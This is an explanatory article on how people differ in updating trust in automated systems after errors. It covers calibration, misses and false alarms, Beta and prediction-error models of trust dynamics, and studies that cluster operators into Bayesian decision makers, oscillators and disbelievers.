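# How people differ in updating their trust in automation after errors

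## Trust, reliance and the effect of an automation error

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of a task for them, such as an autopilot, an alarm, a diagnostic aid or a robot. People usually trust a system more after watching it work and less after watching it fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have measured the size of these changes for more than three decades. Most of their results describe an average user, but individuals can differ greatly from that average, even after watching the same system make the same mistakes.

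Suppose two guards watch camera images of the same site using the same automatic threat detector. After working correctly all morning, the detector sounds an alarm, and both guards see that nobody is there. One guard treats this as a single error in a long run of correct calls and keeps responding to alarms as before. The other stops trusting the detector, checks every image by eye for the next hour, and regains trust slowly or not at all. In *Trust in automation*, a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See (2004) described the same split in several experiments. Some people's trust changed substantially with a system's capability, while other people's changed relatively little.

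### Attitude, action and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here a machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. A guard relies on a threat detector by acting on its output, for instance by reporting a threat without first looking at the image. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about the system shape their trust, trust shapes their intention to use the system, and they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may have little trust in it but use it because they lack confidence in their own manual skill.

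Not all researchers separate trust from reliance. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, found no agreed definition of trust in the literature, and his own definition includes a person's actual use of the automation among the measures of trust. By that definition, a guard who follows an alarm only because there is no time to check it could score as trusting it. Treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour avoids this problem and allows for people whose trust and reliance change separately.

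Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right, and calibration is the match between a person's trust and that reliability. A person over-trusts a system when their trust exceeds what it can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust is the opposite error, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit the controllers offered.

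The size of someone's reaction to an error therefore does not show whether the reaction is sensible. A guard who stays trusting after one false alarm is behaving well if the detector is right 95% of the time, but a suspicious guard is closer to the truth if it is right 60% of the time and happened to do better that morning. Calibration is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because a mark 70% of the way along a line from no trust to complete trust is not an estimate that the system is right 70% of the time.

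### Misses and false alarms

A threat detector can fail by staying silent when there is a threat (a miss) or by sounding when there is none (a false alarm). Its correct outputs are alarms for real threats (hits) and all-clears when there is no threat (correct rejections). In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) set the number of each outcome in advance for a simulated drone-surveillance task of 100 trials. Two of their five conditions show how much a single reliability figure can leave out. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts.

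| Reliability | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Alarms that were right | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 8 | 2 | 36 | 54 | 8 of 44 (18%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| 70% | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

In both rows the detector catches 80% of the threats and gives a false alarm on 40% of the harmless trials. Only the number of threats differs, with 10 in the upper row and 50 in the lower. A participant in the 62% condition has good reason to doubt an alarm but little reason to doubt an all-clear, and a single trust rating cannot express both. If one person attends to the alarms and another to the all-clears, they could give quite different ratings without either being careless.

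After many false alarms, operators may begin to reject the system altogether, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) observed in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that a more transparent system may reduce this effect.

### One rating at the end, or one after every trial

Most early experiments measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the session. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and point out that it does not distinguish between two people whose trust is equal at one moment but changing in different ways. For example, one participant might start at 60 on a 100-point scale and rise gradually to 70, while another starts at 95, drops to 45 after an early failure and recovers to 70. Both would have the same score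 on a final questionnaire, though for much of the session they would have disagreed about whether to follow the machine.

Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging the area under the whole curve of ratings, and found that this captured trust across the entire experience better than the usual final questionnaire. However, the average does not show how the ratings changed over time. A person who stays at 70 throughout can have the same area under the curve as someone who swings between 50 and 90.

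To track how trust changes, researchers ask for a rating after every trial and subtract the previous one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, did this with 75 people and a picture-memory task. Participants first studied 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received a suggestion from an algorithm that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. Each person supplied 39 changes in trust. This method gives detailed data, but its single question may not capture every aspect of trust and repeatedly interrupts the task. Guo and Yang add that people under heavy workload may have no time to answer it.

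### What the average user does

Three regularities recur in these experiments, and Guo and Yang treat them as conditions that any good model of changing trust should meet.

Present trust in automation depends on previous trust. John Lee and Neville Moray found evidence of this in a 1992 experiment, which Yang and colleagues summarise in their 2021 paper. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, setting two pumps and a heater to manual or automatic control, and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and fell steeply when the experimenters introduced a pump fault, which they did twice. Lee and Moray could model each rating from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether there was a fault. In their model, a fault has most of its effect on trust immediately, and the remaining effect fades over the following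 trials.

Failures usually change trust more than successes do. In the picture-memory task, Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the algorithm was right. When the person answered correctly both times, a wrong suggestion lowered trust by 3.7 points on average and a right one raised it by 1.2. When the person was wrong both times, a wrong suggestion lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6. It therefore took roughly three successes to make up for one failure.

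Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that it took many more correct results to offset an error. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For one group, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the lost trust. Both experiments found that an error lowers trust more than a correct result raises it, but their ratios differ widely, which is unsurprising given their designs. The picture algorithm erred in up to 30% of trials, and its users knew from the start that it was imperfect, whereas the diagnostic aid failed once and then worked for two hours. The figure of 20 is also coarse, because Manzey and colleagues collected ratings only between half-hour blocks.

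In 2017, Yang and colleagues found that an average operator's trust changed less and less with repeated use of the same system and then levelled off. But trust can still fall sharply after a long run of successes. A second group in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues saw 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the aid first failed, and their trust then dropped to slightly below where it had begun. Trust seems to settle around the mixture of successes and failures an operator is used to, and this group was used to only successes.

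### Traits that people bring with them

Researchers have tried to explain individual differences by traits people have before they use the system. One such trait is propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust automated systems. Researchers measure it with questionnaire items such as whether the respondent usually trusts machines until there is a reason not to. In the picture-memory experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people with higher propensity ended with higher trust, but propensity had no significant effect on how much trust changed after a given success or failure. They had planned the sample to detect large effects, so they could have missed a modest one.

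The perfect automation schema is a set of beliefs about machines. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues published a two-part questionnaire for it in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). One part covers high expectations, the belief that automation performs almost perfectly, and the other covers all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system that makes any errors is no good. The Big Five are the broad personality traits of general psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness, which some questionnaires label intellect.

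### Four ways to differ

Two people who see the same performance from an automated system can differ in how much they trust it at first, how far their trust drops after an error, how it recovers, and how steady it is between errors. Where a person falls on one of these does not determine where they fall on the others.

Starting trust is a person's level of trust at the start of the first trial. Small differences in starting trust can grow even if people respond to errors in the same way. Lee and See describe how a slightly more trusting operator switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly less trusting one keeps manual control, sees little of what the system can do and has no reason to change their mind.

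The drop in trust after an error varies widely between people. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 analysis, the average loss for each kind of failure was between 3.7 and 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of more than 4 points. A spread about as large as the average implies that some participants hardly reacted while others lost nine points or more. The gains after successes had standard deviations of only 1.0 to 1.7 points, so people differed far more in their reactions to failures than to successes.

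Some of this variation may have little to do with temperament. Trust fell by 5.0 points after an error when the participant's final answer was wrong, but by 3.7 points when the participant had overruled the algorithm and got the answer right. People with better memories would more often answer correctly despite an error, and might look more forgiving for that reason alone.

Once a system works again after an error, trust can recover without reliance recovering too. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust ratings rose slowly over the blocks following the early failure, but participants kept checking the aid's diagnoses as thoroughly as before. They looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the group that had seen no failure. Trust also needs new evidence to recover. Someone who responds to a fault by taking manual control of a pump can no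 longer watch the automatic controller perform, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust may not return fully even after reliability improves.

Steadiness is how little a person's trust ratings swing from trial to trial around their overall trend. It is distinct from the level of trust, though Guo and Yang's three groups (Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers) differ in both. Steadiness is the easiest of the four to misread, because some of the movement in ratings made on a continuous line is only imprecise marking, and a perfectly flat series may come from someone who has a settled opinion or has stopped thinking about the question.

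## Mathematical models of how one person's trust changes

A formula with a few adjustable numbers can reproduce many of the differences between people in starting trust, the drop after an error, recovery and steadiness. It predicts a person's next trust rating from their present trust and the system's latest success or failure. Researchers choose the numbers that best fit each person's ratings, and can then compare people by those numbers. The labels Bayesian decision maker, oscillator and disbeliever are all based on one such formula, the Beta model that Guo and Yang published in 2020.

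### The Beta model

The model consists of two running totals for each person. The first, α, measures good experience with the system, and the second, β, measures bad experience. Both begin above zero because people arrive with an opinion. A success adds an amount *ws* to α, and a failure adds an amount *wf* to β. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the good share of the total:

trust = α / (α + β)

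The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β and whose mean is α/(α+β). Guo and Yang treat each rating as a draw from that distribution, so the model gives a range of likely ratings as well as a best guess. The range narrows as α and β grow.

A person with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 8/10, or 0.80. If *ws* and *wf* both equal 1, an error raises β to 3 and lowers trust to 8/11, or 0.73, whereas a success raises α to 9 and trust to 9/11, or 0.82. The error moves trust four times as far as the success, despite their equal weights, because 0.80 is four times as far from 0 as from 1.

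Some of what researchers call negativity bias therefore comes from arithmetic. In the picture-memory task, Yang and colleagues found that failures moved trust about three times as far as successes. Average trust at the end of that task was 57, 74 and 82 points in the three reliability conditions, and at a trust of 75 points, equal weights for failures and successes would produce the same three-to-one ratio. The ratio alone is poor evidence that people count a failure for more than a success. Fitting the weights gives better evidence, and Guo and Yang found that the failure weight, *wf*, was larger than the success weight, *ws*, for most of their participants.

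Suppose a second person also starts at α = 8 and β = 2 but has a *wf* of 4. One error lowers their trust from 0.80 to 8/14, or 0.57.

### Where trust settles

If a system has reliability *r*, then after *n* trials it has succeeded about *rn* times and failed about (1−*r*)*n* times. The good total has grown by *rn·ws* and the bad total by (1−*r*)*n·wf*. After enough trials the starting values hardly matter, *n* cancels out, and trust approaches a fixed level:

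long-run trust = *r·ws* / (*r·ws* + (1−*r*)·*wf*)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the first person's trust settles at 0.90 and the second's at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. Further experience will not close the gap. Only the ratio of the two weights affects where trust settles, while their size relative to the starting totals determines how quickly it approaches that level.

Both people follow the model exactly, so someone can be a Bayesian decision maker in Guo and Yang's sense and still be permanently miscalibrated. When both weights equal 1, the formula is the standard application of Bayes' theorem to an unknown success rate, with each trial counted once. When *wf* is 4, the formula has the same form but no longer gives a correct estimate of reliability. The second person's trust of 0.69 could be reasonable as an attitude, since a failure may do more harm than a success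 does good, but it would still be a bad estimate of how often the system is right.

Each trial also changes trust less as experience accumulates. After 100 trials with 90 successes, the first person's totals are 98 and 12, and one more error lowers trust only from 0.89 to 0.88. This is sensible if the system's reliability is constant, an assumption Guo and Yang list as a limitation. If a software update cut the reliability to 60%, the first person's trust would still be about 0.85 after 20 more trials.

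### Fitting the model to one person

The model has four numbers to estimate for each person: the starting values of α and β, and the two weights. Guo and Yang imagined a newcomer who rates trust after each of ten training trials. Any candidate set of four numbers implies a Beta curve for every trial, and the higher the curve is at the person's rating, the better the set accounts for that rating. The procedure adds up the logarithms of these heights.

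Ten ratings are little data for estimating four unknowns, so Guo and Yang added a term for how common each set of candidate values was among people who had already used the system, and chose the set with the highest total. This method, called maximum a posteriori estimation, is also Bayesian, but the researchers apply Bayes' theorem, not the participant, so using it implies nothing about how the participant thinks. Because their sample was small, Guo and Yang treated the four numbers as unrelated, although a person's starting opinion and their reaction to errors could well be related.

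The method was tested on data from 39 people who had flown four simulated drones with a joystick while checking their camera images for threats. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each participant in turn was treated as a new user, and the other 38 as earlier users. After the ten training trials, the model received a new trust rating only every tenth trial and predicted the ratings in between.

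Guo and Yang's model had an average prediction error (RMSE) of 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. On the same data, the error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's older time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo, an older model by Xu and Dudek. Guo and Yang attribute the difference to two limitations of the older models. Both are linear, so a failure has the same effect on the hundredth trial as on the first, whereas most participants' ratings varied early and then levelled off. They can also predict trust above 1 or below 0, and researchers have to cut those values off.

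The comparison put Optimo at some disadvantage. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) explains that Optimo infers trust partly from when a person steps in to correct the robot. Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models would work from the robot's performance. They also didn't report the simplest baseline, a forecast that trust stays at the last rating given. This omission matters because much of the accuracy came from recent ratings. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials, while extending the training from 5 trials to 40 reduced it only from 0.076 to 0.068.

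The standard deviation of the error across participants was 0.053, so the model predicted some people's trust very closely and other people's badly. Guo and Yang used this difference when they sorted the 39 participants into groups.

A newer approach has not yet been compared directly with the Beta model. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, Kaneko and Yamada (2024) built a network of causal links between human performance, AI performance, trust and reliance, and used it to predict whether a person would over-trust at the next step. Its predictions were right 90% of the time in a drone task, compared with 59% for the best of three standard time-series models, and 98% compared with 85% in a driving simulation with 49 people. In the driving task, however, they counted a failure to intervene as over-trust, so the network was predicting something closer to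 reliance than to trust as an attitude.

### Successes and failures count, but their order does not

The Beta model summarizes a person's whole history with a system in the two totals, α and β. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) states that α and β are a sufficient statistic for the history of trust, meaning that no further detail about earlier interactions would improve the prediction. One error and nine successes raise the first person's trust from 0.80 to 17/20, or 0.85, wherever the error falls in the sequence.

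The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues is a rough check on this strong claim. Trust ended near its starting level whether the aid's first error came before or after about 20 correct diagnoses, as the Beta model would predict. For someone who starts at α = 8 and β = 2, with *wf* five times *ws*, one error and 20 successes return trust to 0.80 in either order. The results don't contradict the model, but they can't settle whether it is right because they are group averages collected at half-hour intervals.

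The Beta model does not distinguish between a correct suggestion that corrects a participant's wrong answer and one that confirms a right answer. Yang and colleagues found that the first raised trust by 1.9 points and the second by only 1.2. The model also does not distinguish between a miss and a false alarm.

Later versions have relaxed other assumptions of the model. *TIP* (2023) extends it to teams, where a person also revises their trust in a robot after hearing how much a teammate trusts it. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) uses a continuous score for the robot's behaviour to update the two totals at every moment of a task instead of once at the end.

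### Learning at a constant rate

An older idea from the psychology of learning gives recent events more influence. In prediction-error learning, also known as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a person compares what happened with what they expected and closes a fixed fraction of the gap:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for an error. At a learning rate of 0.3, an error lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.56, and a success on the next trial raises it to 0.69. At this rate, the order of outcomes strongly affects final trust. Starting from 0.80, trust ends at 0.98 if an error comes before nine successes and at 0.69 if it comes after them.

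With equal weights of 1, the Beta model is prediction-error learning with a rate of 1/(α+β+1), which falls from 1/11 at the start of the example to 1/111 after 100 trials. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar equivalence for a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. Unlike a Bayesian learner, a constant-rate learner never lowers its rate.

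For that reason a constant-rate learner's trust never settles. On average it equals the system's reliability, but each new outcome pushes it away again. Its long-run variance is the level at which the variation added by new outcomes balances the fading of older variation:

variance = rate / (2 − rate) × *r*(1 − *r*)

At 90% reliability, trust has a standard deviation of about 0.13 with a learning rate of 0.3, and about 0.05 with a rate of 0.05. The table shows five hypothetical people who all start with trust of 0.80 and use a system that is right 90% of the time. The last person has separate learning rates for successes and failures.

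| Person | After one error | After a success on the next trial | Long-run average | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, *ws* = 1, *wf* = 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Beta model, *ws* = 1, *wf* = 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Constant rate of 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Rate of 0.05 after a success, 0.20 after a failure | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

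The second and third people have almost the same level of trust after one error, but their trust diverges after the next success. In the long run, the trust of the person with a rate of 0.3 fluctuates around the system's true reliability and is usually closer to it than the other person's, which stays steady at the wrong level. However, a Beta model fitted to both people would predict the steadier person's trust far more accurately.

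Some oscillators may therefore be fast learners. Guo and Yang did not test this hypothesis, since they grouped people by the size of the prediction error and the level of trust. Trial-by-trial ratings could test it. A fast learner's ratings should fall after errors and rise after successes, and move more when the outcome was less expected. If oscillators are instead marking the scale carelessly, their ratings should have little to do with what the system did. An oscillator may also be reacting consistently to something the model leaves out, such as whether an error was a miss or a false alarm.

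Fast learning is useful when a system's reliability really changes. If reliability falls from 90% to 60%, the trust of a person with a learning rate of 0.3 will on average be close to 0.60 after 20 trials. Trust will still be about 0.71 for a person with a rate of 0.05, and about 0.85 for the first person in the table after 100 earlier trials. However, a fast learner also overreacts to single errors when reliability has not changed.

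Some evidence suggests that people differ in which kind of learning they use. Ostwald and colleagues fitted the Bayesian and constant-rate models to 60 people in their reward task, which involved no AI or automation. The Bayesian model fitted 44 people better and the constant-rate model fitted 16 better, with estimated rates from 0.10 to 0.67. But high rates are hard to measure. When Ostwald and colleagues simulated learners with known rates above 0.5, the estimates barely followed the true values and depended mostly on how much random error the simulated choices contained. This problem is most serious for the people who might be oscillators, though it may be milder for trust because ratings on a continuous scale carry more information than choices between two options.

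### Separate rates for good and bad news

With a small change, prediction-error learning can use separate learning rates for successes and failures. The formula for long-run average trust is then the same as in the Beta model, with the two rates in place of the two weights. Someone whose rate is 0.05 after a success and 0.20 after a failure averages 0.69 with a 90% reliable system, the same as the Beta person with a *wf* of 4, but their trust keeps fluctuating around that level. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a low average rating which model a person follows.

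Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, give a reason to be cautious about treating the two rates as a personality trait, such as how harshly someone judges errors. They asked 200 people to judge, over 50 trials, whether an AI's answer was right, using only the confidence the AI displayed. The AI was right half the time, but for some participants its confidence was too high and for others too low.

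In Li and Steyvers' model, each person has a baseline level of trust and a sensitivity to the displayed confidence, and both change by prediction-error learning. When the AI was overconfident, participants revised their baseline trust faster after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). When it was underconfident, the difference reversed, with rates of 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. Participants thus learned faster from whichever outcomes were more informative about the AI, a pattern that a fixed dislike of errors would not produce. These rates apply to the log odds, so their size can't be compared with the 0.3 in the earlier example.

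Large individual differences remained. In one condition, the AI was more often right when it displayed low confidence, and 44% of participants failed to learn this reversed rule by Li and Steyvers' criterion. After wrong answers, people who learned the rule updated their sensitivity to confidence at a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015 for people who did not. Part of this gap results from the grouping, because Li and Steyvers had first divided the participants by how accurate they became. But the two groups revised their baseline trust at similar rates, which suggests that the difference was specific to sensitivity to confidence rather than a general insensitivity to feedback.

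How a person's trust changes may also depend on the partner. In the Chinese study *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or humans?"), participants in a repeated investment game learned more slowly from bad outcomes when the partner was an AI than when it was human. Their learning rates for good outcomes did not differ significantly.

### Thresholds and unchanged ratings

All the rules so far predict some change after almost every trial, yet many people give the same rating again and again. A threshold model accounts for this by setting a minimum size for each change. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) model a Bayesian learner who changes the reported belief only when it differs from the updated belief by at least a set amount.

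With a threshold of 0.05, the first person in the table would lower their rating immediately after an error, which reduces trust by 0.07, but would not raise it after a single success, which increases trust by only 0.02. If successes continue, the rating first rises after the fourth and rises again after the twelfth. An observer would see the rating fall quickly after errors and rise slowly after successes, although this person weighs the two equally. After 100 trials, no single outcome changes trust enough to move the rating, so the person appears to have stopped learning.

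Biswas and colleagues also define two similar models. In one, the person's report moves only part of the way towards their updated belief, and in the other, the person rounds to a coarse scale. Rounding, like a threshold, produces flat stretches and sudden jumps, whereas partial movement spreads each change over several trials. To test whether data could distinguish such models, they generated artificial sequences of ten trials from each one and checked how often their selection method picked the right model from 13 or more candidates. With their main criterion, the method correctly identified the model of a person who never updates 60% of the time, the threshold model 48% of the time and the model with separate learning rates for good and bad news 40% of the time. It identified the partial-movement model 16% of the time and the rounding model 4% of the time. Ten trials are therefore too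 few to tell with any confidence which model an individual follows.

People can also report no change because they have nothing to revise. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment on how people change a judgement after an AI recommendation, in which 78.6% of observations showed no change. People's first judgements were right 61% of the time and the AI's recommendations 76% of the time. From these figures, the paper calculates that one of its models would predict no change in 55.7% to 85% of observations, since a recommendation that agrees with a person's judgement gives them no reason to change it. These judgements were about the task, not the AI, but a trust rating that stays at 100 after another success may also be unchanged because there was nothing to revise.

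### Comparing groups of people

Some researchers have fitted models to whole groups and compared the parameter values. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, collected data from 581 people who used an obstacle-detecting sensor. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain that trust in this model moves towards three targets at once: the latest experience, a running average of the person's past trust, and a fixed expectation that the person brings to the interaction.

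The fixed expectation in this model affects trust permanently, unlike a starting opinion in the Beta model, whose effect eventually fades. If experience averages 0.9, the expectation is 0.3 and the two have equal weight, trust settles around 0.6. This would be a natural description of a disbeliever. The Beta model can also keep a person's trust near 0.1 with a 90% reliable system, but only with extreme values. Either a failure must weigh 81 times as much as a success, or the person must start with an opinion as firm as a thousand earlier trials. In the second case trust would eventually rise, so a long enough period of observation could distinguish a stubborn starting opinion from a permanent expectation.

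Akash and colleagues reported a goodness of fit of about 80% for the general population and then refitted the model by national culture and gender. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (Hu, Akash and colleagues, 2019) added a second experiment with 333 people to separate the effects of misses and false alarms. Both national culture and gender had significant effects. Participants from the United States trusted the system less than Indian participants did, and misses affected their trust more.

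These are differences between group averages, and two countries can differ on average even when most of the variation is among people within each country. Participants reported only whether they trusted the sensor, which limits what the model can show about individuals. A yes-or-no answer hides most of the small changes in trust that would distinguish a slow learner from someone with a threshold.

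## Laboratory studies that found three patterns of updating

In three experiments, researchers sorted people by how well the Beta model predicted their trust ratings and how high those ratings were overall. They found the same three groups each time: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. X. Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan co-wrote all three studies. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and their average age in each study was between 22 and 25.

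### The three experiments

Guo and Yang found the groups in 2020 when they plotted the Beta model's predictions for the 39 people in the drone task, whose threat detectors were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Most of the predictions matched the ratings well, but some people's ratings differed greatly from them, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang then chose two measures to separate these exceptions from everyone else. This was a reasonable way to explore 39 curves, but because they chose the measures after seeing the data, the first study could suggest the three types but not test them.

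In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 houses in a simulated town with advice from a drone. At each house, the drone recommended either sending in an armoured vehicle or entering directly. The participant's soldier lost 5 points of health after directly entering a house that contained a threat, while using the vehicle took about ten seconds. The researchers told participants that the drone was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

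In this task, a recommendation could protect the soldier's health but take more time. Bhat and colleagues counted a recommendation as a success if following it earned more reward than doing the opposite, with reward calculated as a weighted combination of health and time. Advice to send the vehicle to an empty house therefore counted as a failure, although nobody was hurt. A participant who cared only about the soldier's health might have seen the same advice as sensible caution, and the model would then have predicted a drop in trust that didn't happen.

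Participants in this experiment may also have seen different errors. The drone's recommendations depended on a running estimate of each person's trust, and the planning method was based on the assumption that someone with a trust of 0.3 would follow the advice 30% of the time and do the opposite 70% of the time. Under that assumption, the best way to get a distrustful person to use the vehicle can be to advise against it. Bhat and colleagues added a reward for gaining trust, but it fell to half its initial size by about the 75th house and to zero at the last. Distrustful participants may still have received different and possibly worse advice, which could account for part of the difference between the groups.

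Chung and Yang describe the largest experiment, with 130 participants, in *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics*. They analysed the same data at greater length in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, published in 2024 and revised in 2025. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle at the centre of one display. On another display, they could search four photographs for a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from the joystick task.

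An automatic detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial, and participants could accept this or check the photographs. The detector was right 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% or 70% of the time, depending on the condition. Only the number of threats changed between conditions, from 10 in the 62% condition to 50 in the 70% condition, and the detector distinguished threats from harmless scenes equally well in all five.

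### How the clustering works

The researchers begin by fitting the Beta model to each person and comparing its predictions with that person's ratings. The three studies gave the model different amounts of information, as the table shows. The last figure is calculated from the three groups' averages.

| Study | People | Ratings given to the model | Average prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
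| Guo and Yang | 39 | The first 10, then every 10th | 0.072 |
| Bhat and colleagues | 45 | The first 20, then every 5th | 0.127 |
| Chung and Yang | 130 | All 100 | 0.078 |

Predicting a person's trust is easier when the model receives more ratings, so the same person could have a smaller error in one study than in another. Bhat and colleagues have the highest figure even though their model received ratings more often than Guo and Yang's. One reason may be how Bhat and colleagues defined success, if participants weighed health and time differently than the researchers did.

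The researchers then reduce each person's 100 ratings to two numbers, the prediction error and average log trust. To calculate average log trust, they take the logarithm of each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the results. Guo and Yang chose average log trust to separate out the people who almost always reported zero trust.

Taking logarithms magnifies differences between low trust ratings relative to differences between high ones. The natural logarithms of 0.80 and 0.50 differ by 0.47, while those of 0.10 and 0.01 differ by 2.30, although the second pair of ratings is much closer together. A few very low ratings can therefore change a person's score considerably. Someone who rates trust at 0.80 on 90 trials and 0.01 on ten has an ordinary average of 0.72, but the same average log trust as a person who gives 0.52 every time. A rating of zero has no logarithm, so researchers have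 to replace it with a small positive number, and the number they choose affects how far the most distrustful people's scores are from everyone else's.

Each participant can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each measure. Guo and Yang put both measures on a common scale so that neither would dominate, then grouped the participants with k-means clustering. This procedure starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. It draws sharp boundaries even where people are spread evenly across them, so two people with nearly identical ratings can end up with different labels.

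Researchers have to choose the number of groups, so they run the procedure with several numbers and compare the results. Adding a group always reduces the total distance between people and the centres of their groups. Suppose this total falls from 100 with one group to 55 with two, 25 with three, 21 with four and 18 with five. The elbow rule is to choose the number after which the total falls much more slowly, which here is three. Guo and Yang used this rule, as did Chung and Yang. Bhat and colleagues used both this rule and the silhouette score, which compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group, and both methods gave three groups.

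The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it would be if each had chosen its own measures. Chung and Yang argue that their larger sample supports the view that the three groups are general, but the later studies used the two measures that Guo and Yang had picked to separate the patterns they had noticed. With these measures, any sample with a few very distrustful people and a few erratic ones is likely to produce similar groups. Researchers who sort people by their behaviour have found different groups.

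### Group sizes and reliability

Most of the 130 people in Chung and Yang's experiment were Bayesian decision makers. The table combines the group sizes with results from their longer paper.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 (70%) | 25 (19%) | 14 (11%) |
| Average prediction error (RMSE) | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Trials in which they followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
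| Trials in which they checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |

Chung and Yang detected no effect of the detector's reliability on the share of participants in each of the three groups. This is at most weak evidence that people keep the same type whatever system they use, because reliability varied by only eight percentage points and the 14 oscillators were spread over five conditions, an average of fewer than three in each. Even a large effect on the number of oscillators would have been hard to detect.

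Chung and Yang also ran the clustering separately within each condition, so a disbeliever in their study is someone with low trust compared with others who used the same detector. If a less reliable detector lowered everybody's trust by the same proportion, the group boundaries would move down too, and the share of people in each group would stay the same. Guo and Yang clustered people from all three of their reliability conditions together, so some of their participants may have had lower trust because they had a worse detector.

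### Is it a mistake to check so often?

Disbelievers looked at the photographs in 78% of trials, compared with about half for the other two groups. Chung and Yang had formed the groups from trust ratings alone, so this difference in behaviour is independent evidence that the disbelievers' low ratings reflected real distrust. In this study, the group that reported less trust in the automation also relied on it less.

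Disbelievers lost points on the joystick task because of the extra checking, but they did not lose points on detecting threats. The detector was wrong in about a third of all trials, so they were not necessarily using it badly. The next table, calculated from the outcome counts in each condition, compares three simple policies. The last column assumes that a person who looks at the photographs always judges them correctly.

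| Threats in 100 trials | Alarms that were right | Correct decisions if following every signal | Correct decisions if never reporting a threat | Correct decisions if checking only the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 30 | 46% | 66% | 70% | 94% |
| 40 | 57% | 68% | 60% | 92% |
| 50 | 67% | 70% | 50% | 90% |

In three of the five conditions, a participant who ignored the detector and never reported a threat would have made more correct decisions than one who followed every signal. Never reporting would be a terrible policy for surveillance because it misses every threat, but the comparison shows that following every signal was also a poor strategy in those conditions.

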